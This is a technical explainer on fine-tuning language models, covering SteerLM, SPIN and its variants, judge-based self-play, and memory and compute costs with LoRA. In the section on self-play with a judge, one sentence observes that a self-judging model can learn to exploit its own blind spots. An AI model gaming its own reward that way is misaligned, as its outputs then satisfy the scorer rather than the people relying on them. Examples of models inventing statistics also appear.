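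Rated responses can also be turned into preference pairs. Wang and colleagues made 7,221 pairs for DPO by taking the more helpful response to each training prompt as the chosen one, but they discarded more than a quarter of the prompts because both responses had the same helpfulness score.

### How closely outputs follow the string

In NVIDIA's own tests, the attribute string changed the output in the right direction, though often not by much. In the HelpSteer experiments, raising verbosity lengthened the average answer from 422 to 1,125 characters, but raising complexity moved the reading level only from US grade 8.5 to 9.1.

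Dong and colleagues tested toxicity with 100 prompts written by people to provoke bad answers. An automatic classifier gave the answers an average toxicity score of 0.063 when the toxicity attribute was set to 0 and 0.104 when it was set to 9. Their demonstration of humour used only two prompts. When asked for a joke, the model told one with humour set to 9, but at 6 or lower it replied that it didn't know any.

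These weak effects are possible because the SFT loss doesn't measure whether the policy's output matches the requested scores. It trains the policy to predict existing responses from their scores. Most prompts in the data have only one or two responses, so the policy may have to generate a response that scores 4 after training on one that scored 1 for the same prompt. The bootstrapping step adds correctly labelled examples, but it doesn't push the policy away from responses that miss the requested scores.

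The same attribute string can also mean different things after training with a different scorer. Responses in HelpSteer2 are about three times as long as those in HelpSteer, but their average verbosity rating is only 2.0, compared with 1.5 in HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the default for verbosity and complexity from 4 to 2, which produced better answers.

### SteerLM 2.0

SteerLM 2.0, which Wang and colleagues introduced with HelpSteer2 in 2024, trains the policy to match the requested scores. It starts by working out what an ideal policy would do. By Bayes' rule,

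$$P(y \mid x, a) = \frac{P(a \mid x, y)\, P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} P(a \mid x, y')\, P(y' \mid x)} \;\propto\; P(a \mid x, y)\, P(y \mid x)$$

P(y|x) is the probability that an ordinary SFT model writes the response, and P(a|x,y) is the scorer's probability that the response has the requested scores. Suppose only two responses are possible. The SFT model writes the first 90% of the time and the second 10%, but the scorer gives the first a 10% chance of having the requested scores and the second a 90% chance. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.09 for each response, so the ideal policy writes each one half of the time.

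This has the same form as the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective, with the SFT model as the reference model, log P(a|x,y) as the reward and β equal to 1. The sum in the denominator corresponds to Z(x) and is also impossible to compute for a real model.

The HelpSteer2 scorer outputs a single number per attribute, so SteerLM 2.0 must first convert it into probabilities using a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve over a limited range. The curve's width matches the spread in the human ratings. For a predicted score of 3 out of 4, the standard deviation is about 0.35.

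Training then minimises the KL divergence from the ideal policy to the policy in training, Q<sub>θ</sub>. That would require responses from the ideal policy, which nobody can sample from directly. SteerLM 2.0 instead takes n responses from the original SteerLM model, Q′, and corrects for the difference with importance weights:

$$w_i = \frac{P(a \mid x, y_i)\, P(y_i \mid x)}{Q'(y_i \mid x, a)}, \qquad b_i = \frac{Q_\theta(y_i \mid x, a)}{Q'(y_i \mid x, a)}$$

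The first weight measures how much more often the ideal policy would write the response than Q′ does, up to a constant. The second does the same for the policy in training. Dividing each set of weights by its sum gives w′ and b′, and removes the unknown denominator. The gradient of the loss is then approximately

$$\nabla L \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w'_i - b'_i)\, \nabla \log Q_\theta(y_i \mid x, a)$$

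Take two responses for which the scorer's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, and let all the other ratios be 1:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Normalised weight w′ | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Normalised baseline b′ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight in the gradient, w′ − b′ | +0.25 | −0.25 |

The update makes the first response more likely and the second less likely, whereas SFT would have raised both. The baseline b′ starts at 0.5 for each response because Q<sub>θ</sub> begins as a copy of Q′. Once training has tripled the ratio of the first response's likelihood to the second's, b′ is 0.75 and 0.25, and the update is zero. SteerLM 2.0 therefore has a finite target for each group of responses, as IPO does for each pair, while DPO would keep widening the gap.

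The example doesn't show that, in practice, the ratio between P(y|x) and Q′(y|x,a) can vary enormously between long responses, because it is a product over all the tokens in a response. If its natural logarithm differs by 5 between two responses, one gets about 150 times the weight of the other before the scorer's output is factored in. Most of the update may then depend on a single response.

SteerLM 2.0 also gives up much of the original method's simplicity. In each iteration, the model writes 10 responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and the scorer rates all 200,000. Wang and colleagues ran two iterations, or 400,000 responses in total. Their PPO run with the same base model used about 8,000 responses (64 steps of 128). But SteerLM 2.0 can generate its responses in one go with ordinary inference software and store the weights w before training starts, so the scorer and the SFT model don't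 have to stay in memory.

The gains were small. On MT-Bench, the original SteerLM scored 8.17 with Llama 3 70B, and the two iterations scored 8.24 and 8.28. The total gain of 0.11 is no larger than the difference that Shen and colleagues treat as noise. Scores on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard stayed about the same or fell slightly. (Even without version 2.0, SteerLM did about as well on MT-Bench as DPO and PPO in the same study.)

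These benchmarks measure whether answers are good, not whether they match the requested scores. Wang and colleagues also trained SteerLM 2.0 with only one string, which asked for 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 2 on the other two attributes. Their results therefore don't show whether SteerLM 2.0 makes a model more steerable.

### Independent tests of steerability

Two groups outside NVIDIA have used versions of SteerLM as a baseline for their own methods. Both changed the recipe a good deal.

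In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) tested whether words make better labels than numbers. In their method, ALT, the policy reads a phrase such as "Harmless and very helpful" before it writes a response. For their version of SteerLM, they translated each of their four phrases into a string of scores; this one became `harmful:0,helpful:2`. Both methods started from the same 2.8-billion-parameter SFT model and ran for 20 rounds. In each round, the policy wrote 20 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, GPT-3.5 assigned each response to one of the four categories, and the policy trained on a balanced selection of them.

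With phrases, the number of harmless and very helpful responses rose by 49% and the number of harmful ones fell by half. With numbers, the policy became less harmful mainly by becoming less helpful, because it refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant. In one example, it answered a question about playing a prank on a sister by repeating that the sister was not a living person. Its share of helpful responses didn't improve on the SFT model's. Its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model, also moved far from the SFT model's, while ALT's stayed close.

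The original SteerLM mostly trains on existing responses and has at most one round of bootstrapping. Errors are much more likely to build up over twenty rounds of training on the policy's own text without a KL penalty. But ALT went through the same rounds without drifting, so repetition alone can't explain the failure. Numeric labels may be harder to learn from than words. The policy learned what "very helpful" means during pretraining, but it has to learn the meaning of `helpful:2` during fine-tuning.

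*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested control over the content of answers. Its model, Mancelle-3B, learns during pretraining to follow a separate control signal made up of features such as topics and styles. The baselines were two versions of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, fine-tuned on conversations that demonstrate this kind of steering. One version received a SteerLM-style list of the features with their levels, and the other received an ordinary instruction in words.

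A language model judged whether answers expressed a requested concept. Compared with Mancelle-3B, the SteerLM version followed requests less strongly and the version with instructions followed them more strongly, although Castillo and colleagues note that their comparison favours the version with instructions. In one part of the study, 33 of 50 concepts counted as successfully steered with the SteerLM version, and 47 with instructions.

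That part of the study also trained an attacker to write text that made the model drop the concept. The attacker succeeded for 11 of 33 concepts with SteerLM, 21 of 47 with instructions, and 2 of 37 with Mancelle-3B's main method. Under a different automatic attack, SteerLM kept 73% of its original concept score and instructions kept 85%. SteerLM did better under the first attack and instructions did better under the second, so neither was clearly more robust.

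The main differences from the original recipe are:

| | Original SteerLM | Test against ALT | Test against Mancelle-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the policy | 13 and 43 billion | 2.8 billion | 2.8 billion |
| Source of the scores | a model trained on human ratings | GPT-3.5 | activations inside another language model |
| Attributes | seven, from 0 to 9 | harmful 0–1, helpful 0–2 | content features with levels |
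| Responses | existing datasets | the policy's own | synthetic conversations |
| Rounds of sampling | none or one | 20 | none |

Neither test is a replication, and each comes from the developers of a competing method. But words worked better than attribute strings in both, which is a reason to try plain instructions before building a numerical scorer just to control style. Larger models may learn the numbers more easily, as the 43- and 70-billion-parameter policies apparently did. Neither test varied the requested answer length, where NVIDIA measured the largest effect.

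## How self-play fine-tuning works

SPIN applies the DPO loss to an SFT dataset, which has only one answer per prompt and therefore no preference pairs. Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2024 as an extra stage for a model that gains little from further SFT.

### One round of training

Each round has five steps:

1. The current model writes one answer to each prompt.
2. The dataset's answer becomes the chosen response and the model's answer becomes the rejected one.
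3. A frozen copy of the current model becomes the reference model.
4. The model trains on the pairs with the DPO loss.
5. The trained model writes the answers for the next round.

One prompt in the 2024 experiment asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's answer begins with a disclaimer about having no current data, then gives buses as historically the most popular option. The SFT model instead answered that 55% of commuters drive, 23% use public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk. It probably made these figures up. After one round of SPIN, its answer began with a similar disclaimer and described the options without percentages.

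Chen and colleagues derive the loss from a game between two versions of the model. The new version learns a score that is high for the dataset's answers and low for the old version's. The next policy should then write answers with high scores, with a KL penalty of strength λ for moving away from the old policy. This is the RLHF objective with the learned score as the reward, so it has the same kind of exact solution. If the score is λ log(π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>t</sub>), where π<sub>t</sub> is the old policy, the solution is π<sub>θ</sub> itself, and training the scorer also trains the next policy. The loss is

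$$L_{\mathrm{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\!\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where y is the dataset's answer and y′ is the old policy's. The function ℓ can be any convex, decreasing function with a negative slope at zero. With ℓ(z) = −log σ(z), which Chen and colleagues used, this is the DPO loss with λ in place of β. A linear ℓ would also satisfy the conditions, but it would keep pushing down the score of the model's own answers without limit, much like the unlikelihood training described earlier.

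### How the goal differs from DPO's

DPO learns from comparisons in which the chosen response only has to be the better of two, so the policy can end up writing answers that people like more than any in the data. SPIN trains the policy to match the distribution of the dataset's answers, p<sub>data</sub>, and "chosen" in its loss means only that the answer came from the dataset. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) treats SPIN as adversarial imitation learning, in which a learned reward separates an expert's behaviour from the policy's and the policy changes to reduce the difference.

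SFT has the same target as SPIN, since its loss is also lowest when the policy matches p<sub>data</sub>. With unlimited data and perfect training, SPIN would not improve on SFT. With limited data, the two differ because SFT makes the dataset's answers more likely without using the model's own mistakes, while SPIN makes those mistakes less likely and generates new ones to train on in each round.

### The fixed point and the size of the step

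Assuming that the model can represent p<sub>data</sub>, Chen and colleagues prove that an old policy equal to p<sub>data</sub> minimises the loss for any λ. They also prove that if the old policy differs from p<sub>data</sub>, another policy has a lower loss for at least one value of λ. So p<sub>data</sub> is a fixed point of the method, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

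For the logistic loss, they also give the exact minimum:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The dataset contains A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the old policy writes each half of the time. A pair with A chosen and B rejected then comes up with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the reverse pair with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. In the other half of the pairs, both answers are the same and teach the model nothing. A beats B four times as often as B beats A, so the loss is lowest at a margin of log 4, or 1.39. The margin is λ times the change in the log-odds of A, so a smaller λ requires a bigger change:

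| λ | Probability of A after one exact round | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.569 | 0.622 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.739 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.5 | 0.941 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.999999 | almost 0 |

With λ at 1, the policy reaches the target in one round. With a larger λ it approaches the target gradually, and with a smaller λ it overshoots. Each exact round multiplies the distance from the target, measured in log-odds, by 1 − 1/λ. That factor is 0.8 for a λ of 5 and −9 for a λ of 0.1, so at 0.1 the policy would land nine times as far away on the other side. The rounds converge only if λ is greater than 0.5.

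The 2024 experiment used a λ of 0.1 in the first three rounds, and its scores rose steadily. Training must therefore have stopped far short of the exact minimum each time, presumably because the learning rate was tiny (5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> at first) and each round lasted only two epochs. These settings kept the policy close to the old one, which λ was supposed to do. The formula also assumes that the data shows how common each answer is, but a real dataset has one answer per prompt. The reverse pair therefore almost never appears and, as with single-label DPO, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

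In the fourth and last round, Chen and colleagues raised λ to 5.0 to stabilise training near the target. At that value, a log-ratio difference of 1 gives a margin of 5 and reduces a pair's weight in the gradient from 0.5 to less than 0.01. They had also cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for the last two rounds. The small gain in the final round may therefore be due as much to these settings as to how close the model was to p<sub>data</sub>.

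### Results and cost in 2024

Chen and colleagues started from Hugging Face's SFT version of Mistral 7B, which had been trained for one epoch on UltraChat200k, the roughly 200,000 dialogues used in Zephyr's SFT stage. They sampled 50,000 prompts from that dataset, using only the first exchange of each dialogue. From the second round on, they trained on the new pairs together with those from the previous round, 100,000 in all. They tested the models mainly on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged scores on six tests of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and mathematics.

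The table shows the average, three of the six tests, MT-Bench and the GPU-hours for each round. (The paper numbers its rounds from 0.)

| Training | Average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MT-Bench | A100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 5.94 | – |
| One more epoch of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 | – | – |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 6.46 | 46 |
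| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 6.65 | 81 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 6.78 | 81 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | – | 81 |
| DPO on 62,000 preference pairs | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 | – | – |
| SPIN, round 4, then DPO | 64.05 | 37.98 | 60.07 | 59.68 | – | – |

More SFT on the same dataset made the model worse, while SPIN improved it by five points. This is good evidence that the model's own answers add something useful to the data. However, GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for more than three quarters of the gain, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a point.

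Self-play fine-tuning also needed new answers in each round. When Chen and colleagues instead kept training on the first round's pairs, most of the improvement came in the first two epochs, and training for more epochs never raised the score to that of the second round.

SPIN used no preference data and overtook DPO in its second round. About half of its final 1.85-point lead comes from GSM8K. The leaderboard doesn't test open-ended conversation, which DPO's preference data was meant to improve, and the paper gives no MT-Bench score for the DPO model. Running DPO after the last round of SPIN still added 0.89 points, so a team with preference data has reason to use both.

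On a machine with eight A100 GPUs, generating 50,000 answers took 1.45 hours per round. Training took 4.32 hours in the first round and 8.64 hours in each of the others, because they had twice as many pairs. The four rounds took 36 hours in total, or about 288 GPU-hours. Generation took only 16% of this time, so a faster inference engine would save little time. In NVIDIA's PPO run, generation took two thirds of the time. The share is smaller here mainly because SPIN trains on each answer several times.

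The first round used about as much compute as one of the Zephyr experiments (32 to 64 GPU-hours). The four rounds together used 4.5 to 9 times as much as one Zephyr experiment, and the last round used 81 GPU-hours to gain 0.19 points. Stopping after two rounds would have achieved four fifths of the improvement with 127 GPU-hours.

### NVIDIA's one-round version

Shen and colleagues tried a shorter version of SPIN in 2024. They started from the Mistral 7B base model instead of an SFT model, sampled 50,000 prompts from UltraChat200k and trained for a single round of one epoch, with λ at 0.1. The resulting model scored 7.04 on MT-Bench, so it appears to beat the two models they compare it with, Zephyr's SFT model (6.64) and the model from three rounds of SPIN (6.78).

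Those two scores come from other papers, though, and MT-Bench scores for nearly the same SFT recipe vary a lot between papers. NVIDIA's SFT model scored 6.77, while the one in the SPIN paper scored 5.94. That 0.83-point gap is as large as the entire gain Chen and colleagues measured over three rounds. The advantage shrinks to 0.27 points against NVIDIA's own SFT model, which is the fairest baseline. That is more than the noise on this benchmark, but it comes from one run.

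It is surprising that this worked without SFT, since DPO applied directly to the same base model scored only 4.76 in the Zephyr experiments. The difference is probably due to the rejected responses. Those in Zephyr's preference data were well-formed answers from other chat models, so the loss did not teach the model to avoid bad formatting. The base model wrote SPIN's rejected responses itself, so they would have contained the formatting mistakes that SFT normally removes.

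### The ceiling set by the data

SPIN imitates the answers in its dataset, so their quality limits the result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest overcoming it with a target that changes over time. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) similarly describes the outcome as a "demonstration-level policy".

SPIN can also make a model worse, because its loss doesn't measure which answer is better. If A in the earlier example were the worse answer, SPIN would still raise its probability to 80%. A team could easily degrade a strong chat model this way by training it on an old or carelessly written dataset.

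OpenAI's Turbo models wrote the UltraChat dialogues that supplied the chosen responses in SPIN's experiment, although the paper describes those responses as human. In this experiment, the claim that SPIN needs no stronger model therefore holds only for the training rounds, because the 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate answers that a stronger model had already written. This is closer to distillation, as in Zephyr's SFT stage, than to a model improving without outside help. The experiment also doesn't test how well SPIN works with answers written by people.

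SPIN can also teach a model the style of the dataset's answers without the substance. One question asks about economic growth in the English town of Horsham. The dataset's answer says it has no access to the latest data and suggests where to look. After three rounds, the model also began by saying it had no recent data, but then cited a 2019 PwC report with growth forecasts of 2.3% for Horsham and 2.8% for the region. Precise figures like these had disappeared from its Southampton answer after one round, but now they were back, and they may well be invented. This is a single example, but the model can lower the loss by learning any consistent difference between the dataset's answers and its own, whether or not the difference relates to quality.

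SPIN can even treat a good answer as the rejected one. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) applies self-play to writing spreadsheet formulas, where a program can check the result. In the first round, 71.4% of the model's formulas were identical to the dataset's, but 83.9% gave the right result when run. About one formula in eight was therefore correct but written differently from the dataset's, and the basic version of SPIN would train the model against it.

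### Later rounds and SPIN's successors

The original experiment stopped after four rounds. Two later papers by an overlapping group at Nanjing University and Alibaba ran SPIN for five, and scores fell after the third. Both also propose a replacement. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, started from the Mistral 7B base model, and Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, from the same SFT model as the SPIN paper. Each used 50,000 UltraChat200k prompts and averaged ten tests, though not the same ten:

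| Round | SPIN, base model | SPACE, base model | SPIN, SFT model | T-SPIN, SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 48.42 | 48.42 | 38.56 | 38.56 |
| 1 | 48.51 | 50.18 | 40.07 | 39.75 |
| 2 | 47.82 | 51.48 | 39.84 | 42.56 |
| 3 | 49.33 | 51.83 | 41.14 | 42.79 |
| 4 | 48.61 | 52.03 | 40.92 | 43.23 |
| 5 | 48.57 | 52.43 | 40.62 | 43.47 |

The decline is less than a point in both cases, and it doesn't affect every ability. Between the third and fifth rounds from the SFT model, MMLU fell from 57.74 to 53.59, while IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 14.46 to 22.88. SPIN's small gain from the base model, less than one point at its best, is more striking than the decline.

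Both papers attribute the instability to a vanishing gap between the model's answers and the dataset's. If the two answers to a prompt are identical, the two terms in the SPIN loss cancel and the pair contributes a constant, whatever the policy. If this happened for every pair, any policy would minimise the loss. But this argument requires identical texts, and two answers to an open-ended question are rarely identical even if they come from the same distribution. When only the distributions match, Chen and colleagues' theorem applies and the old policy remains the best.

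The spreadsheet experiment is a useful test because the two formulas in a pair are often identical. Exact matches rose from 71.4% to 76.1% of the model's answers, so most pairs would have contributed nothing to a SPIN loss. Yet performance levelled off instead of collapsing. On a dataset unlike the training data, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 69.1% over the first four rounds and then stayed between 68.9% and 69.2%. Overshooting seems at least as likely a cause of SPIN's decline in chat training, because λ is so small. Noise could also contribute, since the pairs conflict more as the two distributions get closer.

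Wang and colleagues also found likelihood displacement in SPIN. The margin grew during the first round, but the dataset's answers became less likely, only more slowly than the model's own. SPACE avoids this by scoring each answer separately, like a classifier that labels it as real or generated. With one generated answer per prompt, its loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{SPACE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right) + \log \sigma\!\left(-\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

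The first term rewards a higher probability for the dataset's answer, regardless of the other answer's probability. The exact minimum is p<sub>data</sub>, reached in a single round, and SPIN's formula gives the same result when λ is 1. Some of SPACE's advantage could therefore come from the larger coefficient rather than from separating the terms. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared preference losses and found that those scoring the two responses separately did worse than those comparing them.

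Each round of SPACE took 0.83 hours of generation and 3.20 hours of training on eight H100 GPUs, or about 161 GPU-hours for five rounds. Generating three answers per prompt nearly tripled the time and raised the first round's average from 50.18 to 51.25, but by the third round the averages were the same.

T-SPIN, the method in the 2026 paper, removes the reference model and adds a third answer, y<sub>0</sub>, which the initial model writes once before training. With the paper's default settings, the loss is

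$$L_{\mathrm{T\text{-}SPIN}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}\right) + 0.1 \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The second term makes the latest answers more likely than the initial ones, so the model still has something to learn once its answers resemble the dataset's. The first round omits this term because y′ and y<sub>0</sub> then come from the same model. Without this term, the average after five rounds was 41.79, compared with 43.47 for the full method and 40.62 for SPIN.

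Dropping the reference model fixes a mismatch that Wang and colleagues measured in SPIN. For nearly half of the pairs, the dataset's answer had the higher implicit reward but was less likely than the model's own. Dropping it also removes SPIN's fixed point, so training can change a policy that already matches the dataset. Suppose the dataset and the old policy both give answer A 80% of the time and answer B the rest. A is then preferred to B as often as B is to A, so the first term of the loss is lowest when each has a probability of 0.5. T-SPIN therefore relies on short training to stay near a good policy.

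The 2026 paper also claims that T-SPIN matches SFT with a quarter of the data, because two rounds of T-SPIN on 50,000 examples scored 42.56 and SFT on all 200,000 scored 42.01. But the starting model had already been trained with SFT on all of UltraChat200k, so this comparison doesn't show that 50,000 examples are enough. The SPACE experiments are more convincing because SPACE with 50,000 examples beat SFT with 200,000, starting from a base model that had not been trained on the dataset.

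Other groups have tried to stabilise SPIN with less drastic changes. According to *SPACE*, one group draws the rejected answers from a mixture of earlier policies, and another filters the generated answers before training. A simpler option is to use the original method, test the model after every round and keep the best version, which in these experiments came from the third round.

### Self-play methods that add a judge

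Several methods with similar names also train a model on its own answers, but they use a judge to decide which answers are better. In self-rewarding language models, which another group introduced in 2024, the model judges its own answers. It writes several answers to a prompt and scores them, and iterative DPO trains it on the resulting pairs. Self-Play Preference Optimization, also from 2024, uses a separate preference model to compare the policy's answers.

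| Method | Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | from the SFT dataset | from the previous policy | none |
| Self-rewarding models | the model's own, with high scores | the model's own, with low scores | the model itself |
| Self-Play Preference Optimization | the policy's own, with high win rates | the policy's own, with low win rates | a separate preference model |

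With a judge, the quality of the answers is limited by how well the judge can recognise a better answer, rather than by the fixed dataset. Training can also use prompts that have no reference answer. If the model judges itself, its blind spots affect both the answers and the scores, and the policy can learn to exploit those blind spots.

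## Memory and computation worked out for one model

The number of bytes a model takes up per parameter and the number of operations it performs per token give a rough first estimate of the hardware each method needs. In this example, the policy has 8 billion parameters and the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, and every other model a method uses (reference model, reward model, critic or SteerLM's scorer) is the same size.

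### Memory for trained and frozen models

Most teams train with Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. They usually train in mixed precision, which means that the GPU does most of the arithmetic on 16-bit numbers while the optimiser works with 32-bit ones. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted what this requires for each parameter:

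| Item | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 |
| Master copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient, 32-bit | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient, 32-bit | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

DPO in particular could hardly work without the master copy. In bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. Adam typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, and a common learning rate for DPO is 0.0000005, so ordinary rounding would discard every such change. The master copy adds up these changes until they are large enough to alter the 16-bit weight.

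A frozen model needs only its 16-bit weights, or 2 bytes per parameter. In the example, a frozen model takes 16 GB and a model being trained takes 128 GB.

The number of bytes per parameter varies a little with the software. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) also uses 16, while *BAdam* (2024) uses 18 because it assumes 32-bit gradients. Hugging Face's DPO code loads weights in 32 bits unless the user chooses otherwise. The model being trained still needs 16 bytes per parameter (four each for the weight, the gradient and the two averages), but a reference model in the same format takes 32 GB instead of 16.

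### Operations per response

In a forward pass, a model with N parameters performs about 2N operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. The backward pass takes about 4N, because it computes how the loss depends on both the weights and the inputs to each layer. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) both use these factors.

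If T is the number of tokens in a response, and prompts are short enough to ignore, the methods compare as follows:

- **SteerLM** trains on a response (6NT) after the scorer has read it once (2NT).
- **DPO** trains the policy on two responses (12NT), and the reference model reads both (4NT).
- **SPIN** does the same after generating one of the two responses (2NT).
- **PPO** generates a response (2NT). The policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic then each read it (8NT), and training updates the policy and the critic (12NT).

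The table also includes GRPO with a KL penalty and a program that checks the answers. The last column assumes 500-token responses, so NT is 4 trillion.

| Method | Memory for an 8B model | Operations | At 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 128 GB | 6NT per response | 24 trillion |
| SteerLM, policy stage | 128 GB | 6NT + 2NT = 8NT per response | 32 trillion |
| DPO | 128 + 16 = 144 GB | 12NT + 4NT = 16NT per pair | 64 trillion |
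| SPIN | 128 + 16 = 144 GB | 2NT + 16NT = 18NT per pair | 72 trillion |
| GRPO | 128 + 16 = 144 GB | 2NT + 4NT + 6NT = 12NT per response | 48 trillion |
| PPO | 2 × 128 + 2 × 16 = 288 GB | 2NT + 8NT + 12NT = 22NT per response | 88 trillion |

These memory figures exclude activations (the intermediate results that the backward pass needs) and KV caches. Precomputing the reference log-probabilities reduces the memory for DPO and SPIN to 128 GB, though SPIN must recompute them each round. For PPO, the CPU swapping that Shen and colleagues use would leave 256 GB on the GPUs, plus 16 GB for the generation engine's copy of the policy.

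Some of this work happens only once, however many epochs the policy trains for. Three epochs of SteerLM therefore take 20NT per response rather than 24NT, and three epochs of DPO with stored log-probabilities take 40NT per pair rather than 48NT. SteerLM's scorer can also be smaller than the policy. In 2023, a 13-billion-parameter scorer labelled data for a 70-billion-parameter policy, which would have taken about 0.4NT per response.

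### Why PPO takes longer than its operations suggest

PPO uses twice as much memory as DPO in this example, but a PPO response takes only 1.4 times as many operations as a DPO pair. Generation accounts for 2NT of PPO's 22NT operations, or 9%, yet it took 67% of the time in NVIDIA's 70B run.

The comparison needs one correction, because the critic and the reward model ran on separate GPUs in that run. The policy's GPUs performed about 12NT operations per response, of which generation was 17%. Dividing the measured times by the operations shows how unevenly the GPUs worked:

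| Work on the policy's GPUs | Operations | Time per step | Seconds per NT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating responses | 2NT | 35.8 s | 17.9 |
| Computing log-probabilities with two models | 4NT | 4.0 s | 1.0 |
| Training | 6NT | 8.5 s | 1.4 |

An operation took about 13 times as long in generation as in training. If the GPUs had generated text as efficiently as they trained on it, generation would have taken under 3 seconds and the whole step about 21 seconds instead of 54. Even training was far from efficient. An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations a second, and with 128 responses averaging 351 tokens, these GPUs used about 3.5% of that capacity in training and 0.3% in generation. (The true figures are somewhat higher, because this count ignores the prompts.)

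So the operation count poorly predicts how long PPO takes. Software matters more, because without the fast inference engine the same arithmetic took nearly seven times as long. The mismatch between operations and time is smaller for SPIN. In the first round of the 2024 experiment, generation made up about 6% of the operations but a quarter of the time.

The number of samples can affect the amount of computation more than the choice of method does. Three epochs of DPO on UltraFeedback's 64,000 pairs take about 3.1 million NT. The PPO run that Wang and colleagues compared with SteerLM 2.0 in 2024 used about 8,000 responses, or 180,000 NT, which would be a seventeenth of the computation if the models were the same size and the responses the same length. SteerLM 2.0 uses about 14NT per response for generation, three readings and training, or 140NT per prompt with ten responses. A GRPO run with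 16 responses per prompt would use 192NT per prompt.

A budget estimate should therefore start with the number of responses and the measured speed of the software. The formulas are mainly useful for checking whether the models will fit in memory.

### LoRA and the free reference model

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces memory far more than the choice between SFT and DPO does. It freezes the original weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

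$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B A$$

A and B are narrow matrices, the rank r is their shared dimension, and α is a scaling factor. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, but at rank 16 its A and B together have 131,072. Applying LoRA at rank 16 to all the attention matrices of Llama 3.1 8B gives 13.6 million trainable parameters, 0.17% of the total. At 16 bytes each, they take up 0.2 GB, so the trained model needs 16.2 GB instead of 128 GB.

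LoRA also saves computation. The backward pass still goes through every layer, but it doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights. This removes one of the three equal parts of the training computation, reducing the total from 6NT to 4NT. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* gives the same proportion, about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning.

With LoRA, DPO does not need a separate copy of the reference model. LoRA adds small matrices, called an adapter, to the base model. B starts at zero, so the policy is initially identical to the base model, and switching off the adapter recovers that model exactly at any later point. The policy and reference model can therefore share one set of base weights. LoRA reduces memory from 144 GB to 16.2 GB and computation per preference pair from 16NT to 12NT.

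If a team also used LoRA for SFT, switching off every adapter recovers the base model from before SFT, which is the wrong reference. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes merging the SFT adapter into the base weights and then adding a new adapter for DPO. Loading two complete models also works but uses more memory. The team can also keep a frozen copy of the SFT adapter, because one model can hold several adapters and switch between them, as Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains. SPIN uses a new reference in every round, so the team has to merge or copy the adapter each time.

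In principle, PPO saves the most memory. Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration* describes a setup in which one base model serves as the policy, the reference model and the reward model through different adapters, and a small added layer serves as the critic. This reduces the memory needed in the example from 288 GB to between 16 and 17 GB. But the setup doesn't speed up generation, and it requires the reward model to be an adapter on the same base weights. Hugging Face also calls the feature experimental and warns that nobody has tested its convergence extensively.

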